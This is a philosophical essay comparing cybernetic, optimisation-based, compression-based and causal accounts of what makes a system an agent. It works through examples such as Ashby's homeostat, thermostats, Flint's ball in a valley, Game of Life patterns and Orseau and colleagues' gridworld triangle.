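Ashby built a machine that could change its rule. His homeostat, from the late 1940s, had four units, each with a magnet whose position determined the current the unit sent to the others. While the magnets stayed near the middle, the units corrected small disturbances with fixed settings, much as a thermostat does. If a magnet strayed beyond its limits, a stepping switch kept giving its unit new settings from a random list until the machine settled down. Ashby called this ability ultrastability and thought that animals learned on the same general principle. In a passage quoted in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, he claimed that genes can provide a mechanism that will inevitably tend to adapt to whatever environment acts on it.

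A similar switch would restore control of the temperature in the room with the reversed heater. Suppose the multiplier in the thermostat's rule switches between 9 and −9 whenever the temperature leaves the range from 15 to 25 degrees. In freezing weather, the reversed heater takes the room from 18 degrees to 15 in about four minutes. The multiplier then changes to −9, the feedback becomes negative again, and the room returns to 18. The thermostat needs only one change because it has two settings, whereas the homeostat might need many. In both cases, the system's policy changes because its actions have a different effect, as the informal version of the causal account requires.

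This still falls short of the formal version. The weaker heater leaves the room at 16.4 degrees, which is inside the permitted range, so the switch does nothing, although doubling the multiplier would bring the room back to 18. The system looks only for a rule that is good enough, while the theorem in *Discovering Agents* assumes that an agent always finds the best one. The switching thermostat also fails the second condition for a terminal edge. If somebody disconnects the heater, no multiplier can affect the room's temperature, but the multiplier still depends on the weather. It changes in freezing weather, because the room drops below 15 degrees, and stays the same in mild weather. The algorithm would therefore not label the thermostat's output as a decision.

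The dispute between the causal and cybernetic accounts is thus partly about what the feedback has to change. In a thermostat, the error changes the output. In the homeostat, a large enough error also changes the rule that produces the output. Kenton and colleagues summarise the cybernetic view as the claim that an agent's behaviour adapts to achieve an objective, and they cite Ashby as one of its sources. That summary fits both machines. The causal account is an alternative to cybernetics if "adapts" refers only to the output, but it looks more like a stricter version of Ashby's approach if "adapts" also refers to the rule.

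However, the homeostat has to fail before it can adapt. Kenton and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a person that her actions will have different consequences. Someone who hears that the heater has been rewired can adjust its controls before the room gets cold. The homeostat's switching rule is also fixed, so a heater that reversed itself again after every change of settings would defeat it. Perhaps every physical system, including a person, has some fixed rule at the top. If so, the useful question is how wide a range of changes a system can adapt to, which is a matter of degree.

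### What good control hides from an observer

Feedback control also makes it harder to find agents by observation alone. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, which means roughly that causally connected variables will also be statistically related unless the structure of the causal graph rules that out. The usual defence of this assumption is that two causal influences could cancel out exactly only by an unlikely coincidence. For example, exercise burns calories and makes people hungrier, but it would be surprising if the two effects cancelled out exactly.

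A control system can systematically produce near-zero correlations between variables that directly affect each other. Kennaway simulated a controller that changes its output at a rate proportional to the error, and so keeps adjusting until the error is gone. The controlled quantity was the sum of the output and a randomly varying disturbance. Over a run of 1,000 seconds, the controlled quantity had a correlation of 0.043 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the output, although both act directly on it and it in turn drives the output. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in these simulations. The disturbance and the output had a correlation of −0.999, although neither acts directly on the other. An investigator who inferred causal links from these correlations would wrongly connect the disturbance to the output and leave out the controlled quantity.

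Part of the explanation is mathematical. The error in this design is proportional to the output's rate of change, and Kennaway proves that, under mild conditions, a quantity and its rate of change have zero correlation over a long enough period. Control produces the remaining near-zero correlation, because the output offsets the disturbance and almost none of it reaches the controlled quantity. The missing correlations don't depend on fine-tuning, and neither a larger data set nor a small change to the controller will make them appear.

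The thermostat in the model above behaves slightly differently, because it leaves an error of 1 or 2 degrees. When the outside temperature rises by 10 degrees, the room warms by 1 degree instead of 10. In a model without noise, the room and the weather would still be perfectly correlated, because correlation does not depend on the size of an effect. But real measurements contain noise. If the outside temperature varies slowly with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the investigator's thermometer has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, her readings in an unheated room would have a correlation of 0.98 with the weather. In the heated room the correlation would be 0.45, or only 0.05 if the thermostat's multiplier were 99 instead of 9. The heating bill would follow the weather closely. Better control therefore makes it harder to see from temperature records that the weather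 affects the room.

*When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* argues that evolved systems are highly likely to contain mechanisms that violate faithfulness, because they have to maintain various equilibrium states. People and animals, the clearest examples of agents, are full of such mechanisms. Kennaway concludes that methods that require faithfulness cannot be applied to control systems.

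Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that these violations are widespread but thinks they do little harm. His main example is the Watt governor, which admits less steam to an engine as the engine speeds up and more as it slows down. A brief change in the engine's workload affects its speed for a moment but not in the long run. According to Weinberger, one causal model can correctly describe the short run and another the long run, and problems arise only when somebody applies a model to the wrong timescale. He also suggests that such violations make causal reasoning possible, because they keep small disturbances from spreading through everything else. This is a good defence of the models, but it helps less with finding agents. A correct long-run model can show that turning on the oven does not affect the temperature of the room, without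 showing that a thermostat is the reason.

Experiments can show both that the weather affects the room and that something is opposing its effect. If the investigator fixes the heater's output at 18 units and lets the outside temperature rise from 0 to 10 degrees, the room warms from 18 to 28. If she lets the thermostat control the heater, the room warms by only 1 degree. Kennaway describes a related procedure, the Test for the Controlled Variable, in which the experimenter applies a disturbance that should change some quantity. If the quantity hardly changes, she looks for something else that changes in the opposite direction, which may be the controller's output. Kenton and colleagues' procedure also avoids the problem, because it holds all the other quantities fixed, so the thermostat can't compensate. Since the procedure doesn't allow loops among object-level variables, the modeller first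 has to treat the room's temperature at different times as separate variables.

Experiments on control systems have their own pitfalls. Someone who tries to set the controlled quantity directly has to overpower the controller, which may then behave abnormally. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* similarly notes that a governor could not do its job if somebody held the engine's speed fixed. Weaker interventions can mislead too. In Kennaway's example, a candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat reacts to the warm air and turns the heating down. An investigator who had found the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a part of the furnace that detects candles.

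### Goals that are vague, missed or impossible

Philosophers attacked the cybernetic account early on. In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed a critique by Richard Taylor, a reply from two of the original authors, and a rejoinder from Taylor. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper. His targets included their criteria for purpose, their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition.

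The requirements of a final condition and a definite correlation with another event have attracted criticism. A clock with a wound spring seems to meet both. It supplies its own energy, so its behaviour is active, and it always stops a fairly definite time after somebody winds it. Yet the 1943 paper uses a clock as an example of a machine without purpose. A thermostat should count as purposeful, but it has no final condition and keeps working for as long as it has power. The cyberneticians' best answer is to rely on feedback and drop final conditions. The gap between the setting and the temperature controls the thermostat at every moment, whereas nothing about the clock's stopping point influences it on its way there. The snake's strike would then no longer count as purposeful, unless its earlier aiming counts as part of the same behaviour.

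Taylor also remarked that a person does not need to observe his own behaviour to find out his purpose. This is awkward for authors whose method was purely behavioural, and whose own argument for the concept of purpose began with the awareness of voluntary action. They wrote that someone who decides to drink a glass of water selects that purpose, not a set of muscle movements. They could reply that people learn the concept from their own case and then apply it to other things by observing behaviour. That seems reasonable, but it means that the behavioural test detects purpose and may not define it. The causal account is open to the same objection, because it also relies on tests carried out from the outside.

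Israel Scheffler's *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959) raises the problem of goals that a system misses or that do not exist. Missed goals are the easier case, because feedback doesn't require the correction to succeed. A torpedo that runs out of fuel short of the ship was still correcting its course. Goals that do not exist are harder, because *Behavior, purpose and teleology* describes feedback as signals from the goal, and something that does not exist can't send any. Engineers avoid this difficulty by placing the goal inside the controller. In Kennaway's description, a controller compares what it senses with a reference signal of its own. A thermostat set to 40 degrees responds to the gap between 40 and the actual temperature, even if the room has never been that warm and the heater is too small to get it there.

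Feedback control works for quantities that the system can measure, but not for a prospector who is looking for gold in a hill that contains none. She can't measure how far she is from gold or which way to dig. The causal account handles this case better because it identifies her goal by what she would do if the gold existed. Every place in the actual hill is equally worthless, so watching her dig reveals little about what she wants. But if somebody put gold on the eastern side and told her, she would dig there, and if he moved it to the western side and told her, she would dig there instead.

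Some goals could not be achieved in any world an experimenter could arrange. For centuries people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, but mathematicians later proved that this is impossible. An experimenter therefore can't arrange for one method of construction to work and another to fail, even in a simulation. The experimenter could offer a prize and have a judge accept certain false constructions, but a geometer who changed her method to suit the judge would only show that she wanted the prize.

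## Is a system that reliably reaches a target an agent?

A thermostat warms a room again after somebody opens a window. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after somebody kicks it up the slope, but it has no sensor, setting or error signal. The cybernetic account covers the thermostat but not the ball. Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* covers both, because it concerns where a system ends up and not how it gets there.

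### The basin and the target

Flint considers a whole physical system, closed off from its surroundings, and all the arrangements its parts could be in. An optimising system tends to reach a small set of these arrangements, called its target set, from a larger set, called its basin of attraction. It must still head for the same target set after a perturbation, which is a change to its arrangement along the way. For a ball in a valley, the target is the lowest point and the basin is every position in the valley. A kick is a perturbation, and a kick over the ridge takes the ball out of its basin.

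His main computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It keeps a current estimate *x*, starting at 1, and repeatedly replaces it with

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

The first step takes the estimate from 1 to 1.004, and later steps bring it closer to 1.414. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 10 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 6.08, the one after to about 5.2, and the program still ends up at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody overwrote a variable they were using.

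Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can represent, but his code's basin is smaller. An estimate of −1 leads to the negative root, −1.414. An estimate of 0 stays at 0, and an estimate of 30 jumps to about −78 and then diverges. This is compatible with his definition, since he says that every basin has an edge.

Several stable or orderly systems fail the definition. If somebody moves a billiard ball while the others are rolling, the balls all come to rest somewhere else, and a satellite nudged out of its orbit does not return to it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, which led the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan to use it as a counterexample to some definitions of optimisation. Flint answers that the cap does not bring back water that is already outside, so the basin is no larger than the target set. The rock in the pipe fails for the same reason, unless the current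 would carry it back into place.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Optimising systems differ in degree, and Flint proposes three measures. One is robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance the system can undergo, and how large they can be, without changing where it is heading. The ball still reaches the bottom of the valley if its position or speed is changed, but a barrier across the slope stops it. If the valley also contains a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot makes the system more robust to barriers but more fragile to changes in the robot's memory, where a single altered bit may disable it.

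Duality is the extent to which one part of the system does the optimising and another part undergoes it. A robot moving a vase is a clear case. A tree also reaches a target, its full size, from a wide range of starting points. It recovers from losing leaves and branches, and may grow a new trunk if cut down at the base. But Flint argues that no part of the tree does the optimising. Natural selection produced the tree but does not drive its growth. The tree's DNA can do nothing without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that supply them.

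A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no comparable change would make a ball roll to a different place. The tree is in between, because growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

Flint does not claim that all these systems are agents. He treats optimising systems as a wider class than goal-directed agents and a narrower one than AI systems in general. A network that identifies faces in one pass is an AI system but not an optimising system, the tree is an optimising system but not an agent, and a robot with the goal of moving a ball is all three. In the discussion of the essay, a reader asked whether putting a black hole in a galaxy makes the galaxy an optimising system. Flint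 said it does, and that he therefore did not yet have a very good definition of agency. *Defining optimization*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, similarly counts anything that settles into a stable state as an optimiser and describes agents as the more interesting kind. So it is no objection to Flint that a ball isn't an agent. The open question is what to add to his definition to get an account of agency.

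### Reshaping the valley

The causal account suggests that a ball rolling to the lowest point of a valley is not an agent. Suppose that the wind drops the ball 3 metres east of the lowest point, and that a digger then moves the lowest point 2 metres west. The ball now comes to rest 2 metres further west. The digger has changed a mechanism, the rule that leads from the release point to the resting place. If the release point were a decision, its own rule would respond to this change. But the wind drops the ball in the same place as before, and the ball takes the same path down the upper slope if the digger has left that part alone. No mechanism responds to any other, so the procedure of Kenton and colleagues would find no decision and no agent. In a valley with two hollows, a child might choose the release point to get the ball into one of them, and choose differently after the digging. The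 release point would then be the child's decision rather than the ball's.

For Flint, the system is robust because its resting place does not depend on the release point, whereas for Kenton and colleagues, the release point could be a decision only if it depended on its consequences.

We can see what a robot adds by replacing the ball with a cube. The cube does not roll, so the valley is no longer an optimising system. We then add a robot that carries the cube to the east or west end each morning. Its goal is to leave the cube at the lower end, but it must choose before it can see the ground, so it relies on what it learned on earlier days. At first the east end is lower, so the robot goes east. After the digger lowers the west end and the robot learns of the change, it goes west. Its rule has changed because going west now achieves its goal.

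As with the mouse, this response must stop when the choice has no effect, for example because a gardener later moves the cube to an end chosen by coin toss. If it does, the procedure labels the robot's choice as a decision and the cube being at the lower end as the robot's utility.

Flint's robot could be much more robust than the ball and still not meet the causal criterion. A robot with a camera could get the ball past a barrier by following one fixed rule, such as lifting the ball over anything that blocks it, much as a thermostat deals with an open window. To find out whether the rule itself would change, an experimenter has to alter what the robot's movements do, perhaps by reversing its motors.

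### Which part is the agent?

Kenton and colleagues had a reservation about Flint's account because it leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. They doubt that retargetability, which they call "redirectability", could settle this by identifying the decisions in a causal graph, because intervening on almost any variable changes the probabilities of the outcomes. In the example of the cube in the valley, draining the robot's battery, icing the ground or raising one end of the valley would each change where the cube is likely to end up, but none of these involves a decision.

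This underestimates retargetability. Flint requires the change to be microscopic, and the altered system has to reach its new target as robustly as it reached the old one. A flat battery doesn't retarget a robot, because it gives the robot no new target. One reader of the essay noticed that it is easier to retarget an agent through its sensors than through the parts that carry out its actions. If somebody tampers with the robot's height gauge, the robot will take the cube to the wrong end every day, but if a wheel is worn, the robot may correct for it. Comparing the two kinds of change might give a rough idea of where in the system the choice is made.

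The square-root program shows that retargetability is not enough to make a system an agent. If somebody changes the 2 that the program subtracts to a 3, which alters a single bit, it will find the square root of 3 just as reliably. The code that does the optimising is also clearly separate from the estimate it optimises, and the program recovers from large changes to the estimate. It therefore does fairly well on all three of Flint's measures. But its rule would stay the same whatever the printed number was used for, so under the causal account it makes no decision.

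Flint's notion of duality more directly addresses which part of a system is the agent, but his answer is often that no part is. Filan had pointed out that a person without a working liver could not earn money, and asked whether the liver is therefore an optimiser of income. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there is generally no answer to which part of such a system does the optimising. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Flint therefore intended what Kenton and colleagues consider a gap.

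Flint also came to accept that duality is a poor guide to agency. A reader pointed out that a well-designed AI should keep working when it loses a server or some of its data, even though it is still the part that optimises the rest of the world. Flint agreed and said that present-day AI systems are dualistic largely because they depend on computers that must be left undisturbed. The same reader doubted that the tree's lack of separate parts stops it from being an agent, since it grows towards light and drops its leaves in time for winter.

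The causal account gives a more useful answer because it looks for decisions among variables, without dividing the system into physical parts. The direction in which a shoot grows could be a decision even if no separate part of the tree makes it. If an experimenter made growth towards the light harmful to the tree, the shoot would probably still grow that way, which would make the tree more like the thermostat than like the robot with the cube. However, a modeller has to choose the variables first, and the procedure can't find a decision that the modeller has left out.

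Retargeting also differs from the intervention that Kenton and colleagues make on a utility, because it changes the robot and leaves the valley as it was. One of Flint's examples is flipping a sign in the robot's code, so that the robot works to put the ball at the highest point. In an intervention on the utility, the digger changes the valley by lowering the west end, and the experimenter watches whether the robot follows.

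A system can pass either test and fail the other. If engineers froze the robot's rule after training, they could still retarget the robot by editing its memory, but it would keep carrying the cube east after the digging. A prospector will go to whichever part of a hill she hears has gold, but nobody knows of a microscopic change to her brain that would make her search just as persistently for silver. The tests coincide when the goal is written down outside the agent. If somebody swaps the blueprint in Flint's sealed chamber, the system of builders and materials has a new target. For the builders, the swap is a change in the world, and they follow the new blueprint because they are paid to build whatever is on it.

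### Optimisation in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021), by Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, defines two of Flint's measures in Conway's Game of Life, a convenient setting for making these ideas exact. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules don't separate agents from their environment. Kumar also co-wrote *Discovering Agents* (2022).

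They represent a possible agent as a finite pattern of live cells, *p*, and its environment as another pattern, *c*, called a context. Placing *p* in *c* gives a starting position, *c*(*p*), and the rules determine everything that follows. A target *P* is a set of positions. The pattern *p* is robust for *P* within a set of contexts *C* if the game reaches *P* from *c*(*p*) for every *c* in *C*. The basin of attraction is the largest *C* for which this holds. The pattern is retargetable for a set of targets if, for each target, some small change to *p* makes it robust for that target within the same set of contexts.

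Their counterpart to the ball in the valley is the eater, a small pattern that destroys gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. If the context contains only gliders heading for the eater, only the eater is left on the board at the end. A glider is like the satellite because it does not return to its path after being diverted. A glider gun, which keeps producing gliders, is retargetable because rotating it can send them into any quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer is also retargetable, because a different input gives a different output.

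The computer also suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, that change may happen by accident in the pattern's environment. For example, if a stray glider alters the computer's input, the computer will produce the wrong output. Krakovna and Kumar present this as a possible trade-off, not a theorem.

Like the causal account, this test is counterfactual, because it puts the same pattern into different contexts. But the eater passes the test without adapting. The investigator also has to decide which cells make up *p* before the test begins, so the definitions assume the division between agent and environment that Kenton and colleagues wanted Flint to provide.

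Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar proposal in the discussion of Flint's essay. He defined a task as an environment together with a target set, and said that an object solves the task if adding it turns the environment into an optimising system for that target. The robot solves the task of getting the cube to the lower end, but so would a layer of grease that made the cube slide down by itself. Shah distinguished the two by their generality, which depends on how many different tasks an object can solve and how well it solves them. Grease can solve very few. Shah also noticed that, under his definition, an accounting program solves the task of producing correct accounts if its environment includes an accountant. To avoid this, he suggested requiring the system to reach its target even if the human behaves differently.

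Flint liked the definition of generality but pointed out a complication. A robot that can take a vase to many places needs to be told which one, and strictly speaking, entering a new destination in its memory makes it a different object. He suggested thinking of a general agent as a scheme that produces a suitable object for each goal.

### Learning, time and size

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reviewed *The ground of optimization* and argued that it leaves out learning. In her view, agency is optimisation plus learning. An agent can steer any world in a class of possible worlds towards an outcome without first knowing which one it is in. She thought the omission matters for safety. If optimisation alone were the danger, the same theory would have to cover pandemics, since bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming. Those problems need very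 different solutions from the ones AI needs.

Kosoy's criterion is close to the causal one. A mouse that could be in a world with the cheese on the left or on the right, and finds out which by trying, also changes its policy when somebody moves the cheese. But Kosoy requires the agent to find out for itself, whereas Kenton and colleagues allow the experimenter to tell it. Both requirements exclude the ball, which reaches the lowest point of a reshaped valley without having learned where that point is.

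Kosoy also considered the perturbation requirement in Flint's definition redundant, because a system that reaches the target from everywhere in its basin must also reach it after any perturbation that leaves it in the basin. This is right for a single push, which only gives the system a new starting point. But a steady wind changes how the system moves at every moment, so a ball that recovers from any single push may never reach the bottom in a strong, steady wind.

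Another reader objected that optimisation does not have to take time. To minimise *x*² − 6*x*, a program can work out the slope, 2*x* − 6, set it to zero and solve directly for *x* = 3, without improving an estimate step by step. Overwriting one of its variables halfway through would probably ruin the result. Flint asked why it was a problem for his definition to involve time. The reader answered that a mathematical optimisation problem does not involve time, so it would be surprising if solving one had to. The causal account avoids this difficulty because it compares what a system would do under different conditions, and a single choice under each is enough.

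The requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin has a further problem. Daniel C, in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), points out that the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system never turn into the same state. If each state in the basin leads to a different target state, the target set must contain at least as many states as the basin. For the ball, friction turns its energy into tiny movements of the atoms in the valley floor, and those movements depend on where the ball started. The target is therefore small only if one describes the system by the ball's position and ignores the atoms.

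According to Daniel C, an agent can narrow the range of states that one part of the world might be in only if the information about its earlier state is kept somewhere. Suppose the robot finds the cube in any of eight equally likely places and always moves it to the same final place. The cube's original position carries 3 bits of information, which can go into the surroundings as waste heat or into the robot's memory as a record of where the cube was. If the robot's memory already matched the cube's position, the robot can use that match to move the cube without increasing disorder anywhere else. This analysis divides the world into an agent, the thing it optimises and the rest, which Flint wanted to avoid. But the analysis doesn't identify agents, because the valley floor takes up waste heat from the ball in the same way.

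Even with a simplified description, the size of a basin can be arbitrary. One reader imagined a program that only sets a variable to zero. If the variable has 8 bits, 256 starting values lead to one final value. If it has 64 bits, about 18 billion billion do, although the task is no harder. Krakovna and Kumar faced the same problem. They considered counting positions, counting live cells and measuring the length of the description each set needs, but left the choice open. They also withdrew an early example, the empty board. They had noticed that stray cells which soon die out make no lasting difference to any finite pattern, so the standard they had used for the empty board would have made every finite pattern an optimising system.

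Some goals have no target set. Somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed she has reached. Several readers therefore suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, which ranks all states from worse to better, and asking whether the system keeps moving up the ranking despite perturbations. Flint admitted that his definition can't handle such goals, but he worried that every system would then count as optimising, because for anything a system does, somebody can invent a ranking that it moves up. One could accept only rankings with a short description, or only those that explain the behaviour more briefly than the alternatives do. Flint thought this might work but considered it risky.

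## Can an agent be recognised because a goal describes it briefly?

Two years before Flint's essay, Orseau and colleagues proposed a test of whether a goal explains a system's behaviour more briefly than a description of the system as a device does. Newton's laws, for example, predict a falling stone's path without assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground, and that goal wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola.

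### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The method assumes that somebody has already picked out the system, which receives an input and produces an output at each step. A device description gives a probability for each possible next output, based on the history so far. The observer doesn't know which device she is watching, so she lists the candidates and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Her overall probability for the recorded outputs is the weighted average over the list, which statisticians call a mixture:

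*M*(device) = sum over all devices of (weight × probability of the outputs under that device).

An agent description starts from a utility function and an environment. The observer uses these to work out which action at each step would bring the most utility, giving less weight to later utility. Agents make mistakes, so she allows a probability ε that the agent takes some other action. She doesn't know ε, so she averages over every value from 0 to 1.

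Suppose one action is best at each of *T* steps and the system takes it every time. For a given ε, the probability of this is (1 − ε)^*T*, and the average over all values of ε is 1/(*T* + 1). For ten correct actions out of ten, this gives a probability of 1/11. If there are four possible actions at each step and the system gets one of the ten wrong, the probability falls to 1/330. *M*(agent) is the weighted average of this probability over all the goals on the observer's list.

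Before seeing any behaviour, the observer considers agents and devices equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(agent) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device)).

This is also a comparison of lengths, because an efficient code gives shorter strings to more probable records. The ideal length for a record with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits. Writing down ten moves one by one, with four possibilities each, takes 20 bits. If all ten are the best moves towards one of four goals, naming the goal takes 2 bits and the moves take only about 3.5 more.

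### A triangle among four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can move up, down, left or right, and the experimenters can make it follow any path. Their agent descriptions contain only four goals, one for each balloon, with the best moves calculated from a map of the grid. In their device descriptions, each move depends on the triangle's last move and what is in the cell ahead of it. This gives 24 possible contexts, each with its own probabilities for the four moves.

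The description lengths below are negative log likelihoods, measured in units of about 1.44 bits. A difference of *x* units corresponds to odds of e^*x* to 1.

| Path | Device cost | Agent cost | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
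| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | about 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| The same path, if goals can't change | 64.49 | 92.14 | about 1 trillion to 1 for device |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The circling triangle shows that something is not an agent just because its behaviour has a short description. Its behaviour is easy to compress as a set of reactions, but none of the four goals helps to compress it. The same is true of a triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall. The rule for turning explains everything it does, so adding that it wants to avoid walls explains nothing more. Kenton and colleagues leave out this comparison with devices when they summarise the account as saying that an agent's behaviour can be compressed with respect to an objective.

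The inefficient route gets higher odds of being an agent's than the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detour. The probability of being an agent therefore does not measure how well the system pursues its goal.

When the triangle changes balloons, its classification as an agent or a device depends on whether the agent descriptions allow a change of goal. If the goal is fixed, half the journey looks like a series of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues therefore added a small probability of switching goals, which falls as the path gets longer. This changed the odds from a trillion to one in favour of a device to 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent.

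Giving each move a probability of one quarter would give the random path a description length of 138.6, which is shorter than either mixture achieves. The probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device therefore means only that the device mixture described the path slightly more briefly than the other mixture did. In *First-principles definitions of agents*, a lecture that compares several such proposals, Baltieri (2023) noted that it isn't clear what happens when behaviour can't be compressed. In this experiment, the formula still gives a fairly confident answer even though neither mixture explains the path. An observer should therefore look at the two description lengths as well as the final probability.

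### One choice is too little to compress

The first objection from Kenton and colleagues concerns systems with very few possible behaviours. If a mouse chooses once between left and right, recording the choice takes one bit. Naming one of two goals, such as cheese on the left or cheese on the right, also takes one bit, so the goal gives no shorter description of the behaviour, however clearly the mouse wants cheese.

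Orseau and colleagues' formulas confirm this. For a single choice, both mixtures give a probability of 1/2, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 0.5. Watching the mouse for longer doesn't help if its situation stays the same. If it goes right 100 times in a row, both mixtures give that sequence a probability of 1/101. They also agree if it goes right 70 times and left 30 times, because with two actions and one context, an unknown rate of error is the same thing as an unknown probability of going right.

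But longer histories do help if they include different circumstances. In the icy world described earlier, the two usual places for the cheese and the two kinds of floor make four combinations. A mouse that wants cheese settles on right, left, left and right in these four cases. A table of these choices takes four bits. Specifying that the mouse's goal is to get cheese rather than avoid it still takes one bit, because its choices then follow from how the world works. The saving of three bits corresponds to odds of 8 to 1 in favour of an agent.

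Allowing for errors weakens the evidence. With one settled choice from each of the four worlds, Orseau and colleagues' formulas give 1/16 for the device mixture and 1/5 for the agent mixture, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is 0.76. After only one change, when the mouse chooses right and then left, the probability is 0.57.

The objection is correct if we only watch the mouse in one unchanging world. The causal account could not identify an agent from that record either, because its test is to change the world. If both accounts can use the results of those changes, the compression account also favours an agent. The causal account still has an advantage in small cases, because an experimenter who has established that the mouse's policy responds to the cheese can draw an arrow after one change, while the compression account needs more changes before the odds become convincing.

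### The rock and the replayed route

The other objection concerns systems whose behaviour is optimal by accident. The rock in the pipe does exactly what something trying to stop the water would do. Kenton and colleagues write that the compression-based approach may therefore count the rock as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They don't consider the rock an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

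Orseau and colleagues could reply, much as Dennett does about his lectern, that "it stays where it is" is about as short as a device description can be, and that a goal of blocking water adds nothing. But this reply works only if the observer's list of devices includes that simple one. The device mixture in the gridworld estimates behaviour separately for each context. Suppose an observer uses it for a rock that stays put at ten different water pressures, with each pressure as a separate context and moving as the only alternative. The device mixture gives this behaviour a probability of 1/1,024. The agent mixture, with blocking the water and letting it through as the two possible goals, gives it 1/11, so the probability that the rock is an agent is 0.99. Orseau and colleagues designed this device mixture for the grid, and their general proposal would correct the mistake by giving more weight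 to simple devices.

A triangle that replays a stored list of moves is a harder case. If the list happens to lead straight to a balloon, the approach gives the triangle odds of about 940 to 1 of being an agent, the same as if it were looking for the balloon. Baltieri describes this as a general limitation of the approach, which cannot separate agents from systems that merely behave like them. Followers of Dennett may not regard that as a defect, since he held that having goals is nothing more than being reliably predictable in terms of them. But the replaying triangle is not reliably predictable in this way, because the prediction fails if somebody moves the balloon.

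An observer who can find enough pipes of different widths can discover that a rock blocked one by accident, without widening any pipe as an experiment. For example, a rock 8 centimetres wide might end up in each of ten pipes in turn, from 1 to 10 centimetres wide. The system's output is the width of the plug. An agent that wanted to stop the water would match the pipe's width every time, but the rock matches it only once. If the goal is to block pipes, Orseau and colleagues' agent formula gives these results a probability of about 1 in 43 billion. A device description that ignores the pipe gives them a probability of about 1 in 92,000, so the odds are around 460,000 to 1 in favour of a device.

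The observer does have to know how the cases reached her. Suppose a river carries rocks of every size into a set of pipes. Small rocks wash through, large ones never get in, and each pipe catches one that fits. If she examines ten blocked pipes, she finds ten perfect matches, as if something had chosen each rock to suit its pipe. She could widen one pipe and see that the rock inside it doesn't grow. But if she counts the river as part of the system, new rocks will come to fit the wider pipe, so she also needs the causal account's further check, which here means building a bypass that keeps the water flowing whatever is in the pipe. The river would still leave larger rocks in wider pipes, so it isn't selecting them in order to stop the water.

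Natural variation may also leave out the changes that matter. The two commuters' diaries, for example, include no day with a leaky umbrella. Orseau and colleagues' method can use records from deliberately altered worlds, but it doesn't require the observer to create them. A system with fixed rules that handles every observed situation well can therefore score highly as an agent under this method, but not qualify under the causal account, because it wouldn't adapt to a change in what its actions do. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo would be such a system.

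### Goals made to fit

All these calculations used a short list of sensible goals. Without such a list, any fixed rule of behaviour is optimal for some goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, construct one by giving a reward of 1 for doing what the rule prescribes and 0 for anything else. With a goal built this way, the triangle that runs in circles is perfectly rational, because every turn it makes earns the full reward.

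One might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann studied a related problem, how to infer what a person wants from what she does when nobody knows how rational she is. An explanation of her behaviour needs a reward function and a planner, which is a procedure that turns rewards into actions. They show that the trivial reward, paired with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward, is almost as simple as any other explanation. The argument has three steps:

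1. Take the shortest combination of a planner and a reward function that produces her behaviour.
2. A short program can run that planner and so recover the behaviour.
3. Another short program can turn the behaviour into the trivial reward.

The trivial explanation is therefore longer than the shortest one by at most the length of these additional programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the explanations people would accept are longer still, because they have to include the details of human biases. For example, if a person pays too much for chocolate after seeing an irrelevant number, a full explanation must include the size of her bias, whereas the trivial explanation is that she likes paying that price.

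This result is less of a problem for Orseau and colleagues, because they ask whether a goal describes the behaviour better than a device does. The trivial goal contains a complete description of the behaviour, so it is about as long as the device description. It therefore cannot make a simple device a clear case of an agent, but it can prevent us from confidently classifying the system as a device. If the trivial goal is 3 bits longer than the device description, the odds in favour of a device can never exceed about 8 to 1. The odds of over 250 million to 1 for the circling triangle depend on excluding such goals from the set considered.

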